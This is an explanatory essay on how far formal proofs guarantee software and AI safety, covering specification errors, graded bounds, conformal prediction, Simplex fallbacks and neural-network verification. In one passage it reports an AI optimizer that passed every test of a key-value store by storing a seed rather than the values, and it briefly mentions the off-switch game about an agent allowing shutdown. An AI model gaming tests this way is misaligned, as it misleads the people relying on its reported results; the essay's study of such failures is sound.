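IronSpec also includes a cruder check that inspects the form of a specification without proving anything. It warns the user if the conditions on the output don't depend on the input, or if they leave any part of the output unconstrained. The faulty sorting specification triggers the first warning. On six real verified systems, these warnings led the researchers to five specification errors. Two were in Amazon's AWS Encryption SDK, where the specifications of the top-level encryption and decryption functions were so weak that a function that always returned a single zero byte would have satisfied them. In all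 five cases the code appeared to be correct, but a later change could have introduced a bug and still passed verification.

Mutation testing normally means planting small faults in a program to find out whether its tests detect them. The same idea works for proofs. If a proof still succeeds after someone plants a fault in the program, the specification doesn't cover whatever they changed. IronSpec alters the specification instead of the program. If the program also satisfies a stricter specification, the original permits behavior that the program never shows, and the developer should ask whether anyone wants it.

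For example, the tool might change ≤ to < in the sorting specification. A program that always returns the empty list satisfies this stricter version, so the proof still succeeds and the tool alerts the developer. With a real sorting program and the full specification, the same change should make the proof fail, because a sorted list can contain the same number twice.

IronSpec alters a specification in one place at a time, discards any alterations that are vacuous or no stricter than the original, and reruns the whole proof with each of the rest. The researchers alter specifications rather than programs because specifications are shorter and because software can often determine which of two is stricter. Across 14 specifications, eight of them with planted errors, the proof still succeeded with 61 alterations, 13 of which the researchers judged to be false alarms. By examining the 61, they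 found errors in two of the six real systems. In one of these, a verified file server called daisy-nfsd, the specification for two operations would have allowed a server that always returned an error. Finding this took an hour or two, and daisy-nfsd's developers said they already knew about it.

Goldweber and colleagues found ten errors using all their methods combined, with at least one in each of the six real systems, and the systems' developers confirmed them. This is good evidence that verified software often has specification errors, but six systems are too few to estimate how often, and we don't know how many errors the researchers missed. Mutation testing may miss a mistake that the program and the specification share. It also found nothing when the researchers paired a faulty sorting specification with a correct program, because the proof depended on extra details of the program and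 failed for every alteration.

Finally, someone else can test the specification by trying to build on it, as Appel and colleagues recommend. Anyone who tried this with Amazon's top-level specifications would have found that they weren't enough on their own to prove that decrypting an encrypted message returns the original. Finding someone independent is harder when AI models write the program, the specification and the tests.

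### When AI models write the code

Researchers once asked an AI optimizer to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves values under names and returns them on request. It reported about six times the original throughput and passed every correctness test, but it had stopped saving the values. The benchmark generated its values from a starting number, so the program stored that number and recreated the values when asked. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, use this case to separate three gaps:

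- The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and the requirements they have written down. Nobody had written that the store must keep whatever values its users supply.
- The model gap is the difference between the conditions that developers assume and those in the real world. The benchmark's values were predictable, but users' values needn't be.
- The evaluation gap arises when an evaluator accepts a program that violates the written requirements under the assumed conditions, usually because tests cover only some executions.

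A sound proof closes only the evaluation gap. Someone could have proved the faster store correct for the same requirements and the same predictable values.

Krentsel and colleagues also argue that nobody can generally certify that the requirement gap is closed, because that would require knowing how people would judge every relevant behavior of the system. People can't list these judgments in advance, partly because they form some of them only when they see the system working. For instance, a manager may not realize that large refunds need human approval until an AI agent has paid one. Training a network to predict people's judgments doesn't solve the problem, because different rules can fit all the past judgments but give different answers in new cases.

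They allow an exception for narrowly bounded tasks. Requiring an 8-bit adder to output (x + y) mod 256 for every pair of inputs fully captures what people want if they care only about the sum, but it doesn't cover speed or power consumption. Similarly, the two conditions above fully determine the right answer when sorting whole numbers, but not how long the program may take. For other systems, they recommend finding out after each failure whether the program, the requirements, the assumed conditions or the evaluator was at fault, and correcting it. This is a position paper with illustrative cases, so it doesn't measure how well the recommendation works.

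Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, give the gaps slightly different names but agree that verification can't close the requirement or model gap. In their approach, a person addresses the requirement gap before anyone writes the program, by approving a list of what developers must demonstrate. Evidence from the system in use addresses the model gap.

They tested part of their proposal on three small web services with 46 planted faults. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote each program and its tests. A second instance of the same model then wrote tests from the specification alone and added more after reading the program. Over five runs, the second instance's tests detected an average of 95.4% of the faults, compared with 85.1% for the first instance's tests. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, did no better than the first instance when it took the second instance's role.

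These figures are about whether programs match their specifications. A result more relevant to the requirement gap comes from one specification in which Sion and April deliberately left some questions open. In at least three of five runs, the Claude verifier that started from the specification alone asked whether a payment request could have an empty idempotency key, the label that stops a repeated request from charging someone twice. The builder never asked this, and neither did GPT-5.5, which had also started from the specification alone. None of them asked whether an administrator may read every user's documents. The verifier also sometimes guessed at an answer. In two runs, its tests required programs to accept passwords containing characters that can't be encoded, which the specification didn't settle, so a correct program would have failed review. The study didn't test the step meant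 to address the requirement gap, because no human approved a list of requirements.

One can also derive a specification from working code. Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, did this with the payment system of his own restaurant. The system keeps the records of the register, the card terminal and the payment company in agreement. AI agents built a formal model of it, and the model's core reproduced all 101 steps he had recorded from the running code.

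But this match only shows that the model describes the code accurately, including the code's mistakes. In two of the recorded scenarios, the system charged $16.80 for a $21.80 order and marked the order as paid, and the model had to reproduce this error to get a perfect score. To find such errors, Dubray needed separate properties, such as "no lost charge", which he took from the code's comments and mechanisms. With these, the audit found seven flaws in the system's failure handling, and he reproduced three by running the code.

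The model of the system's surroundings had no comparable check. The recordings came from an emulator of the payment company's service, and the emulator had the same origins as the code. One experiment on the company's own test server showed that both were wrong. When the system repeats a payment request, the server's reply gives the original payment's identifier inside a link. The code and the emulator both used a separate field that doesn't exist in the real reply, so an entire recovery procedure could never run.

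A draft of the repair also issued refunds automatically. Dubray, as the restaurant's owner, rejected this because it would have given every employee the power to issue refunds, and he acknowledges that the formal methods could not have revealed the problem. He studied only one system, his own, and Claude models both wrote and audited the code, but his most important findings are unfavorable to his own work.

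### Can anyone validate "do no harm"?

A restaurant owner can say whether a refund was acceptable, but it is much harder to validate a specification that an AI system does no harm. Formal definitions of harm exist, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) offers one as a starting point. The definition uses a causal model, which describes how variables affect one another and can be used to work out what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The model gives each outcome a utility and includes a default utility, the level that is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if it causes an outcome worse than the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

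We can test this definition on an example, as we would a sorting specification. Suppose a hospital's AI system doesn't offer a patient an expensive treatment, and the patient dies. The system caused harm if the default is what happens to treated patients, but not if it is what happens to untreated patients. The definition takes the default as given, so somebody has to choose it, and people are likely to disagree about that choice.

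Harm also has competing definitions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes causal accounts, in which a decision harms someone if it causes them harm, from counterfactual accounts, in which it harms them if they would have been better off without it. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian whom another car would otherwise have hit just as hard. The first car harmed the pedestrian on the causal account but not on the counterfactual one. Given either definition, a verifier could prove that a system never does harm, but people would have to decide which definition they meant.

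Defining harm to one person isn't enough, because most decisions affect many. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) points out that adding up harms assumes that a given amount of harm counts equally whoever suffers it. It also quotes a description of the concept of harm as "a Frankensteinian jumble". Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "safety" in AI has gradually expanded to include less severe problems and new kinds of problem, so a specification that people once approved may stop matching what they mean by the word. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects to the aim of making AI systems follow human values, because it presumes that people have a stable and identifiable set of values.

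These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could validate a general definition of harm, but a safety specification doesn't always need one. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. The sorting specification omits human welfare, which is fine because the program can only return a list of numbers.

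Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, makes a similar reply in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. His example is a machine that makes DNA. A biosafety board might draw up a list L of permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper would stop an AI system from making any others. The specification is that the machine makes a sequence s only if s ∈ L. He doesn't propose that software determine which sequences are safe for humans.

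All the validation methods above apply to this specification. Experts can review the list, and testers can request sequences both on and off it. Someone can try to prove that the specification has an expected consequence, for example that nobody could join permitted sequences to make a forbidden one. A machine that never makes anything satisfies the specification, just as a file server that always returned an error would have satisfied daisy-nfsd's. The specification therefore needs a second condition, that the machine makes permitted sequences on request. Laboratories that use the machine would soon notice if the list left out something they needed. The board still has to judge what is safe, but it can consider one sequence at a time and correct its mistakes.

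It is less clear how far this approach extends. In the same discussion, a critic who had attended the workshop where researchers drafted the proposal called it "risible" to claim that anyone will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. The DNA example is a counterexample if it counts as non-trivial. Another commenter asked how to specify that an AI system won't exploit human psychology. A list of permitted sentences wouldn't work, because the same sentence can inform one person and manipulate another.

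A commenter on an Alignment Forum discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* doubted that reducing any simple quantity necessarily makes a system safer, and expected that a system restricted enough to be safe would do nothing useful. This objection is stronger against a general limit on an AI system's behavior than against a gatekeeper on one machine, since the gatekeeper leaves the system able to be useful in other ways. Großmann raises a different problem, that harm can emerge from interactions among many systems and people even if no individual system is misaligned. Each system might then obey its own prohibitions while the group causes damage that none of those prohibitions covers.

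Narrow prohibitions are most promising where an AI system can act only through a channel that people can monitor and describe precisely, such as a DNA synthesizer or a payment system. Developers can validate each prohibition separately and prove that the system obeys it, but each proof supports only a claim about that prohibition.

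## What is left of the guarantee when an assumption fails?

Suppose engineers have validated a specification and proved that the software in the car meets it, but one of their assumptions turns out to be false. The theorem applies only if its assumptions hold, so it implies nothing about whether the car will stop in time.

What people can expect instead depends on what else somebody has proved or built:

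- There may be no stated fallback, as with seL4's information-flow theorem when an operator leaves interrupts on.
- There may be a graded bound, a theorem whose promise weakens as the violation grows, as differential privacy's does when one person contributes several records.
- The system may detect the violation and switch to a safe mode, a simpler way of operating that engineers have verified separately.

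Papers about cyber-physical systems seldom offer robustness, where a guarantee persists under limited modeling errors and disturbances, or resilience, where a system recovers from faults or degrades gracefully. Of the 496 tags that Li and colleagues gave to the guarantees in their survey, 11% were for robustness and 4% were for resilience. They concluded that most of this research is about normal conditions.

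### How hard does the car hit?

In the braking example, the car first travels 10 m at 20 m/s while the brakes take effect. If the sensor detects the obstacle at 43.3 m, this leaves 33⅓ m for braking. A constant deceleration b over a distance d reduces the square of a car's speed by 2bd, so the speed w at which it reaches the obstacle satisfies

w² = 20² − 2 × b × 33⅓

With b = 6 m/s², as the engineers assumed, the right-hand side is 400 − 400 = 0, and the car stops just as it reaches the obstacle. With b = 5.9, the right-hand side is 400 − 393.3 = 6.7, so the car hits the obstacle at about 2.6 m/s. With b = 4, the right-hand side is 400 − 266.7 = 133.3, and the car hits at about 11.5 m/s.

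The theorem that the car never hits the obstacle applies in neither case. But an impact at 2.6 m/s is at jogging pace, while one at 11.5 m/s (42 km/h) can kill a pedestrian. The equation, which simplifies to w = 20√(1 − b/6) for any b up to 6, is a graded bound, so it shows this difference where a yes-or-no theorem doesn't.

Even a small shortfall in an assumption can weaken the guarantee a lot. If a car's brakes are 1% weaker than assumed, the car still has 10% of its initial speed at the point where it should have stopped, because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. The degradation looks gentler when measured by kinetic energy, because the car keeps 1% of its energy if the brakes are 1% too weak and a third if they are a third too weak.

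Engineers can use such formulas to decide which assumption to check most carefully. If the delay is 10% longer than they assumed, the car travels an extra metre before braking and hits at 3.5 m/s. If the deceleration is 10% lower, it hits at 6.3 m/s, so if both errors are equally likely, engineers should check the brakes more carefully than the delay.

Another option is to leave a margin. If engineers require the sensor to detect obstacles at 60 m, the car has 50 m for braking and can stop in time if it decelerates at 4 m/s² or more. The yes-or-no theorem then covers wetter roads, but it still implies nothing about decelerations below 4 m/s².

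### Input-to-state stability

Control engineers have a general form for graded bounds, which Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989. They describe a system by its state x, such as a car's distance from the center of its lane, and an input u, which affects the state from outside. Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, lists disturbances and estimation errors among the things an input can represent. So u can measure how badly an assumption such as "there is no wind" or "the sensor is accurate" fails. A system is input-to-state stable if, at every time t,

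|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(sup |u|)

Here sup |u| is the size of the largest input so far. The first term depends on where the system started and shrinks to zero as time passes. The second is zero if there is no input and grows with the largest input. In lecture notes, Göksu derives a version for linear systems in which the first term decays exponentially and the second is a constant times the largest input.

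For example, suppose a lane-keeping controller steers a car back toward the center at a speed proportional to its distance from it, while wind pushes the car sideways at u metres per second:

dx/dt = −0.5x + u

Solving this equation gives |x(t)| ≤ |x(0)|e^(−0.5t) + 2 sup |u|. If the car starts 1 m from the center and the wind never pushes it at more than 0.1 m/s, then after six seconds it is within 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25 m of the center. With three times as much wind, the second term rises to 0.6 m. If the lane has 0.9 m to spare on each side, a car that starts in the center will stay in its lane as long as the wind pushes it at no more than 0.45 m/s. The engineers have replaced the assumption that there is no wind, which is usually false, with a limit they can measure.

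The same bound covers a faulty sensor. If the camera misjudges the car's position by up to 0.2 m, the controller's correction is wrong by up to 0.1 m/s, which has the same effect as wind of that strength. The car may end up 0.2 m from the center.

Stability without disturbances doesn't guarantee a bound like this. In the system dx/dt = −x + xu, where u is the disturbance, the state always returns to zero when u = 0, as it does in the lane example. But if u stays even slightly above 1, any nonzero state grows without limit.

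An input-to-state bound covers only the violations that the disturbance input u represents. If the tires lose their grip, the steering no longer moves the car as the equation describes, so the bound does not apply. Some results outside control theory also depend on how far an assumption fails. In the off-switch game, an AI agent decides whether to let a person switch it off, and its incentive to allow this depends on how often the person errs.

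### Conformal prediction when the data change

Conformal prediction depends on the assumption of no distribution shift, and there is now a graded bound for when that assumption fails.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to obstacles, and engineers have 99 measurements that they didn't use to train it. In ordinary conformal prediction, they sort the network's errors on these measurements from smallest to largest, find that the 90th is 1.2 m, and report each later estimate as plus or minus 1.2 m. The method assumes that a new measurement is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the 100 measurements were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than 1.2 m. This probability is called coverage.

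Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let engineers give each old measurement a weight between 0 and 1, usually with higher weights for more recent ones. For a target coverage of 1 − α, they proved that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · d_TV(R(Z), R(Zⁱ))

Z is the whole sequence of measurements, including the new one, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with the new measurement and the i-th swapped. R converts a sequence of measurements into the network's errors. The factor w̃ᵢ is the i-th weight divided by the sum of all the weights, where the new measurement has weight 1. The total variation distance, d_TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. If the measurements are exchangeable, swapping two of them doesn't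 change the distribution of the sequence, so every distance is 0 and the full coverage remains. Otherwise coverage falls by at most the sum of the distances, each multiplied by its w̃ᵢ.

When the measurements are independent, each distance in the sum is at most twice the distance between the distributions that the i-th measurement and the new one came from. Suppose the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 with each measurement, and the engineers have 1,000 old measurements and a target of 90%. With equal weights, the average distance between distributions is at most about 0.05, so the guaranteed coverage falls by twice that, to about 80%. If they instead multiply the weight by 0.99 for each step into the past, Barber and colleagues' formula limits the loss to 2 × 0.0001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.02, and the guaranteed coverage is 88%.

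A sudden change, such as a car entering thick fog, is worse because there is no guarantee just after it. With the same weights, the loss of coverage is at most 0.99^k once k measurements have arrived since the change, so the guaranteed coverage is 53% after 100 measurements and 85% after 300.

The weights do not lower the guaranteed coverage if the data turn out to be exchangeable, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) confirms for weights fixed in advance. But they reduce the effective sample size, which tends to widen the intervals. If every old measurement had zero weight, coverage would never fall, but the interval would include every possible number and so be useless.

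Barber and colleagues tried the method on two and a half years of data about electricity transfers between two Australian states. Intervals with a 90% target covered 85.2% of the true values with the ordinary method and 89.0% with weights. When they shuffled the data, which makes them exchangeable, the ordinary method covered 89.9%, so changes over time caused the shortfall. They also predicted changes in Democratic votes between the 2016 and 2020 US presidential elections, using counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the rest. The ordinary method covered 74.3% of the true values in that test.

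To promise a particular number, engineers must also assume a limit on how fast the distribution changes, and somebody has to check that new assumption. Barber and colleagues think a rough idea of how the data change is usually enough for choosing weights. But if a new measurement is nothing like the old ones, they say, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions. They also leave open whether software could detect from the data that coverage is at risk.

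The bound is also less useful for rare failures, because the loss is added to the permitted error rate. A loss of 0.02 raises a permitted rate from 10% to 12%, but it raises a permitted rate from 0.1% to 2.1%, which is 21 times as high.

### Simplex: switching to a verified controller

For many complicated components, nobody can prove even a graded bound. Engineers can still use such a component if a simple, verified one is ready to take over. Lui Sha described this design, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) summarizes it as combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

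Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives an example using sorting. Suppose engineers have verified BubbleSort, a simple but slow program, and can't verify a faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the list only through a small verified component, which doesn't allow it to add, delete or change any item. When the fast program finishes, this component checks that the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, BubbleSort sorts the list. The system therefore always meets the full sorting specification, which requires the list to be in order and to contain the same items as before, whatever the fast program does. Sha points out that this would be true even if a person did the sorting instead of the fast program.

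Software can easily check whether a list is in order, but it usually can't tell whether a steering command is the right one. Sha's solution is to reject any command that would leave the simple controller unable to recover, and let the rest through. His example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller for normal flight and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

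In the braking example, an unverified network could drive, with a simple controller ready to brake fully. Switching software would keep calculating the stopping distance at the current speed. At 20 m/s with an obstacle 60 m ahead, the network has 16.7 m, or about 0.8 s, to slow down or steer away before the simple controller must take over. With this design, the proof that the car can stop doesn't depend on how the network works.

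It still depends on the brakes, however, and a safe mode can't protect people from a false assumption that it also relies on. The switching software calculates the stopping distance by assuming the same 6 m/s² of braking as the original theorem. If a wet road allows only 4 m/s², the simple controller takes over at 43.3 m, as designed, and the car hits the obstacle at 11.5 m/s. A ModelPlex monitor would detect the weak braking, but only after braking had begun.

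Sha lists three other things engineers have to verify. Faults in the complicated component must not be able to corrupt the simple one or the switching software. The simple component must run on time. And it must work correctly despite every fault the engineers have agreed to consider.

The system must also act on the warning. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) describe the failure in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Two computers controlled the movement of fuel between tanks. The one in charge gave the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate unit monitored fuel levels and could generate a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer was designed to ignore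 it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers did this to avoid false alarms.

False alarms are a problem because an unnecessary switch to a safe mode can itself be dangerous. A car can usually stop, and a reactor can shut down, but an aircraft has to keep flying. If its safe mode turns off a faulty subsystem, something else must take over that subsystem's work.

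### When nobody knows whether the assumptions hold

So far the engineers have known which assumption was false and by how much. Before deployment, they usually have only some degree of confidence that all their assumptions are true. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use a basic rule of probability to work out how much this matters. They were writing about scientific arguments that a catastrophe is very unlikely, but the rule applies equally to proofs. If X is the event that the system fails and A is now the event that all the assumptions hold, then

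P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

Suppose a proof establishes that, if its assumptions hold, a system's probability of failure during a mission is one in a billion, and the engineers are 95% confident in those assumptions. The overall probability of failure is then about 10⁻⁹ plus 0.05 times the probability of failure when an assumption is false. If the engineers know nothing about that last probability, it could be as high as 1, so they can claim only that the overall probability of failure is at most about 5%.

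The system may fail in far fewer than 5% of cases, but the proof is no reason to think so. To support a lower figure, the engineers need evidence about the 5% of cases where the assumptions don't hold. If they have good evidence that the system fails in at most one in 1,000 of these, the overall bound falls to 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000. Tests in which the assumptions held don't provide this evidence, just as thousands of successful stops on dry roads are weak evidence of how well a car stops on ice.

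Graded bounds can preserve part of a guarantee when an assumption fails. Suppose an obstacle appears at exactly 43.3 m, and the only doubt is about the brakes. The engineers are 95% sure that the brakes deliver at least 6 m/s², 99.9% sure that they deliver at least 5.9 m/s², and certain that they deliver at least 4 m/s². The yes-or-no theorem lets them conclude only that the probability of a collision is at most 5%. The formula for the speed at impact lets them add that the probability of hitting the obstacle at more than 2.6 m/s is at most 0.1%, and that an impact at more than 11.5 m/s is impossible.

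Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. They think one in 1,000 is an optimistically low chance of a flaw. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

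Ord and colleagues say that doubt about an argument is more likely to raise an extremely low estimate than lower it, because almost any alternative is higher. The correction matters much less for modest claims. If a conformal interval has a 10% chance of missing the true value, a one-in-1,000 chance that the whole argument is wrong raises this to at most 10.1%.

"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes errors in an argument's background theory, its model and its calculations. Machine-checked proofs greatly reduce the risk of a mistake in the calculations but not the risk of one in the model. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Even a perfect check of their arithmetic would not have revealed the omission.

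A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Physicists had calculated that a collider at Brookhaven, New York, had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of destroying the Earth by producing strange matter. Part of their evidence was that cosmic rays had not already destroyed it. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that this reasoning was incomplete, because nobody would be left to observe a destroyed planet. When they corrected for this, the estimated risk was even lower.

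### "Possibly perfect" software

Independent arguments also help, because a second one may still be sound when the first is flawed. Littlewood and Rushby developed an engineering version of this idea, which began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Sizewell B has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, far too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so it was allowed to fail in up to one in 1,000 emergencies. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults.

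Normally, engineers can't multiply the failure rates of two such systems. If each fails in one emergency in 1,000, both may fail together much more often than once in a million, because an emergency that is difficult for one is probably difficult for the other. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking a different question about the simple system. They call it perfect if it would never have a critical failure, however long it was in use. Let p be the probability that the complex system fails in a randomly chosen emergency, and q the probability that the simple system is not perfect. Their argument has three steps:

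- Both systems can fail together only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect.
- To be cautious, assume that an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does.
- Whether the simple system is perfect doesn't depend on which emergency occurs. So if p and q are known, learning that it is imperfect reveals nothing about whether the complex system will fail this time, and the probability of both is p × q.

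A proof of correctness is evidence that a system is perfect but doesn't make it so, because the specification may be wrong.

In practice, assessors don't know p and q, and a single mistake could affect both systems, for instance if their designers misunderstood the same requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that such a shared cause is present, and assume that it would make both systems fail. The bound becomes approximately C + p × q. With C = 10⁻⁵, p = 10⁻³ and q = 10⁻², the probability that the reactor doesn't shut down when it should is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 50,000.

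With q = 10⁻², the assessors are only 99% confident that the simple system is perfect. That confidence alone would support a failure bound no better than 1%. The complex system lowers the bound because it usually works even if the simple one is imperfect. Similarly, if the engineers in the earlier example were 95% confident in their proof, a backup that fails one time in 1,000 would reduce their bound from 5% to about 6 × 10⁻⁵, provided that C is 10⁻⁵.

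As p and q shrink, shared causes soon account for most of the bound. If p and q were each 10⁻⁴, their product would be one in 100 million, but a C of 10⁻⁵ would keep the bound at about one in 100,000. British nuclear regulators recommend against claiming a figure below 10⁻⁵ for shared causes. Littlewood and Rushby count the A340 incident as essentially a shared-cause failure, because the same mistaken idea of how to judge a fuel computer's health affected both the choice of computer and the handling of the warning.

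They also describe a method by Littlewood and Povyakalo that doesn't require separate estimates for shared causes. Assessors "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If they are 95% confident that p is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that q is below 10⁻⁴, they can be 85% confident that the combined probability of failure is below 10⁻⁸. But under Ord and colleagues' formula, the overall bound is still 15% unless something is known about the other 15% of cases. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that the method gives only a level of confidence, not an overall probability of failure.

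### Are these confidences just guesses?

A skeptic could say that all of these calculations start from made-up numbers, and the researchers largely admit this. Littlewood and Rushby write that nobody has experience assessing probabilities of imperfection, and that they have little idea what values assessors would choose. Ord and colleagues say much the same about the probability of disaster when a safety argument is flawed.

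*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar objection about the risks of AI by comparing them with those of the Challenger launch. The engineers who warned against that launch had no large statistical trials to rely on either. When people have to make a choice, and doing nothing is one of the options, they have to rely on experts' rough estimates.

This is a good reason to make estimates, but they aren't equally trustworthy for every purpose. A rough guess is enough to reject a claim of one in a billion. Unless something is known about the cases in which an assumption is false, doubt about the assumptions outweighs the proved figure whether confidence in them is 95%, 99% or 99.9%. Supporting a claim of one in 50,000 is much harder, because C, p and q all have to be about right.

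Of these three, only p is easy to measure. Littlewood and Rushby think that realistic random testing can support values of p down to about 10⁻⁴. Estimates of q and C could improve if people kept records of how often verified systems turn out to be faulty. Goldweber and colleagues found discouraging specification errors, but the rate of such errors can't simply be used as an estimate of q, because code can be correct even when its specification is wrong.

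## How far have proofs been tied to AI systems that run?

An AI agent usually consists of a trained network that selects actions and ordinary software that carries them out. Researchers have proved theorems about both parts. The network is harder to verify because its behavior comes from thousands to billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Proofs about the surrounding software resemble those about seL4 and have some of the same gaps.

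### Local robustness

Many theorems about networks concern classifiers, which give each input a label, such as the digit in a photograph. Someone can often change an image so slightly that no person would notice, and yet get a different label. A network is locally robust at an input if no change up to a certain size does this. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, state the property formally. Let x\* be the input, ε the size of the largest change to consider, and fᵢ(x) the network's score for label i. The network chooses the label with the highest score, which at x\* is y. It is locally robust there if

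f_y(x) ≥ fᵢ(x) for every label i and every x with ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ε

Researchers often measure a change by the largest difference in any single number, so each pixel's brightness may move by at most ε.

Nobody can try every x, so verifiers calculate bounds on the scores instead. The simplest method uses intervals. Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

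Let z = h₁ + h₂ − 0.7 be the score for label y minus the score for the only other label. The label stays y as long as z is positive. At x\* = (0.6, 0.2), z is 0.4 + 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.5.

If ε is 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. So h₁ is at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and h₂ is at least 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Therefore z is at least 0.1, and the network is locally robust.

If ε is 0.15, the same calculation gives lower limits of 0.1 for h₁ and 0.5 for h₂, so it proves only that z is at least −0.1, which doesn't settle whether the network is robust. The network is still robust, because z equals 2x₁ − 0.7 throughout this range and never falls below 0.2. The interval method gave a looser bound because it combined the lowest h₁, which requires x₂ = 0.35, with the lowest h₂, which requires x₂ = 0.05.

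Verifiers reduce this problem by keeping formulas instead of numbers, so that x₂ cancels out, or by splitting the range of x₂ into parts. If we split it at x₂ = 0.2, the interval method gives z ≥ 0.05 in each half, which proves robustness. But large networks may need a huge number of splits.

Local robustness is also a weak specification. It requires a label to be stable but doesn't require it to be correct, so a network that gives every image the same label satisfies it at every input. A proof for one photograph also doesn't cover a different photograph of the same object.

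### How large are the networks?

Researchers compare their verifiers at an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes that year's 25 benchmarks and ranks seven tools. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won.

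These five benchmarks show the range:

| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Labels small photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| cGAN | Generates road images and estimates the distance to a vehicle in them | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
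| VGGNet16 | Labels photographs | 138 million | About 150,000 |

A benchmark's presence in the competition means only that teams could try to verify it. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest cGAN network has 68 million parameters but only five inputs, each varying within a small range. Some VGGNet16 problems allow only one pixel to change, while others allow every pixel to change.

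The ViT networks are transformers, the design that large language models also use. The α,β-CROWN team deliberately made them small, with two or three layers, and replaced one type of internal calculation with another. Large language models have billions of parameters, more than 10,000 times as many as these networks. The ViT networks label only about 60% of unaltered photographs correctly. Each test checks whether the label stays the same when each color value changes by at most 1/255.

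Some benchmarks also replace the network that people use with one that is easier to verify. Databases can use a tree of small networks to find records, but verifiers couldn't handle the switch from one network to the next, so one benchmark uses a single larger network instead. Another uses a simplified version of the object detector YOLOv2, in which a much smaller network does most of the processing. Proofs about these substitutes help compare verifiers, but they don't apply to the original networks.

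In safeNLP, the proof covers only the last part of the system. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network then classifies that list. The benchmark's designers generated variations of each sentence, drew the smallest box that contains all their lists, and asked whether the small network gives every point in the box the same label. They suggest using such networks to screen what people type into chatbots. But the proof is about the boxes, so it covers a new sentence only if the language model maps that sentence to a point inside one.

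Other benchmarks have specifications closer to what people want. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last. Some of its specifications require the prediction to stay within an expected range whenever the sensor readings are within given ranges. An engineer can judge whether such a rule makes sense, which is much harder for a limit of 1/255 on changes in color.

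In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on how often small transformers, trained to pick the largest of a few numbers, give the right answer. Running a network on every possible input always proves such a bound, but this quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. They therefore looked for "compact proofs", which are shorter because they use an understanding of how the network works. A more faithful understanding led to tighter bounds, but small errors with no apparent structure accumulated and weakened the bounds. Their specification has an advantage over local robustness, because a network that always gave the same answer would score badly on it.

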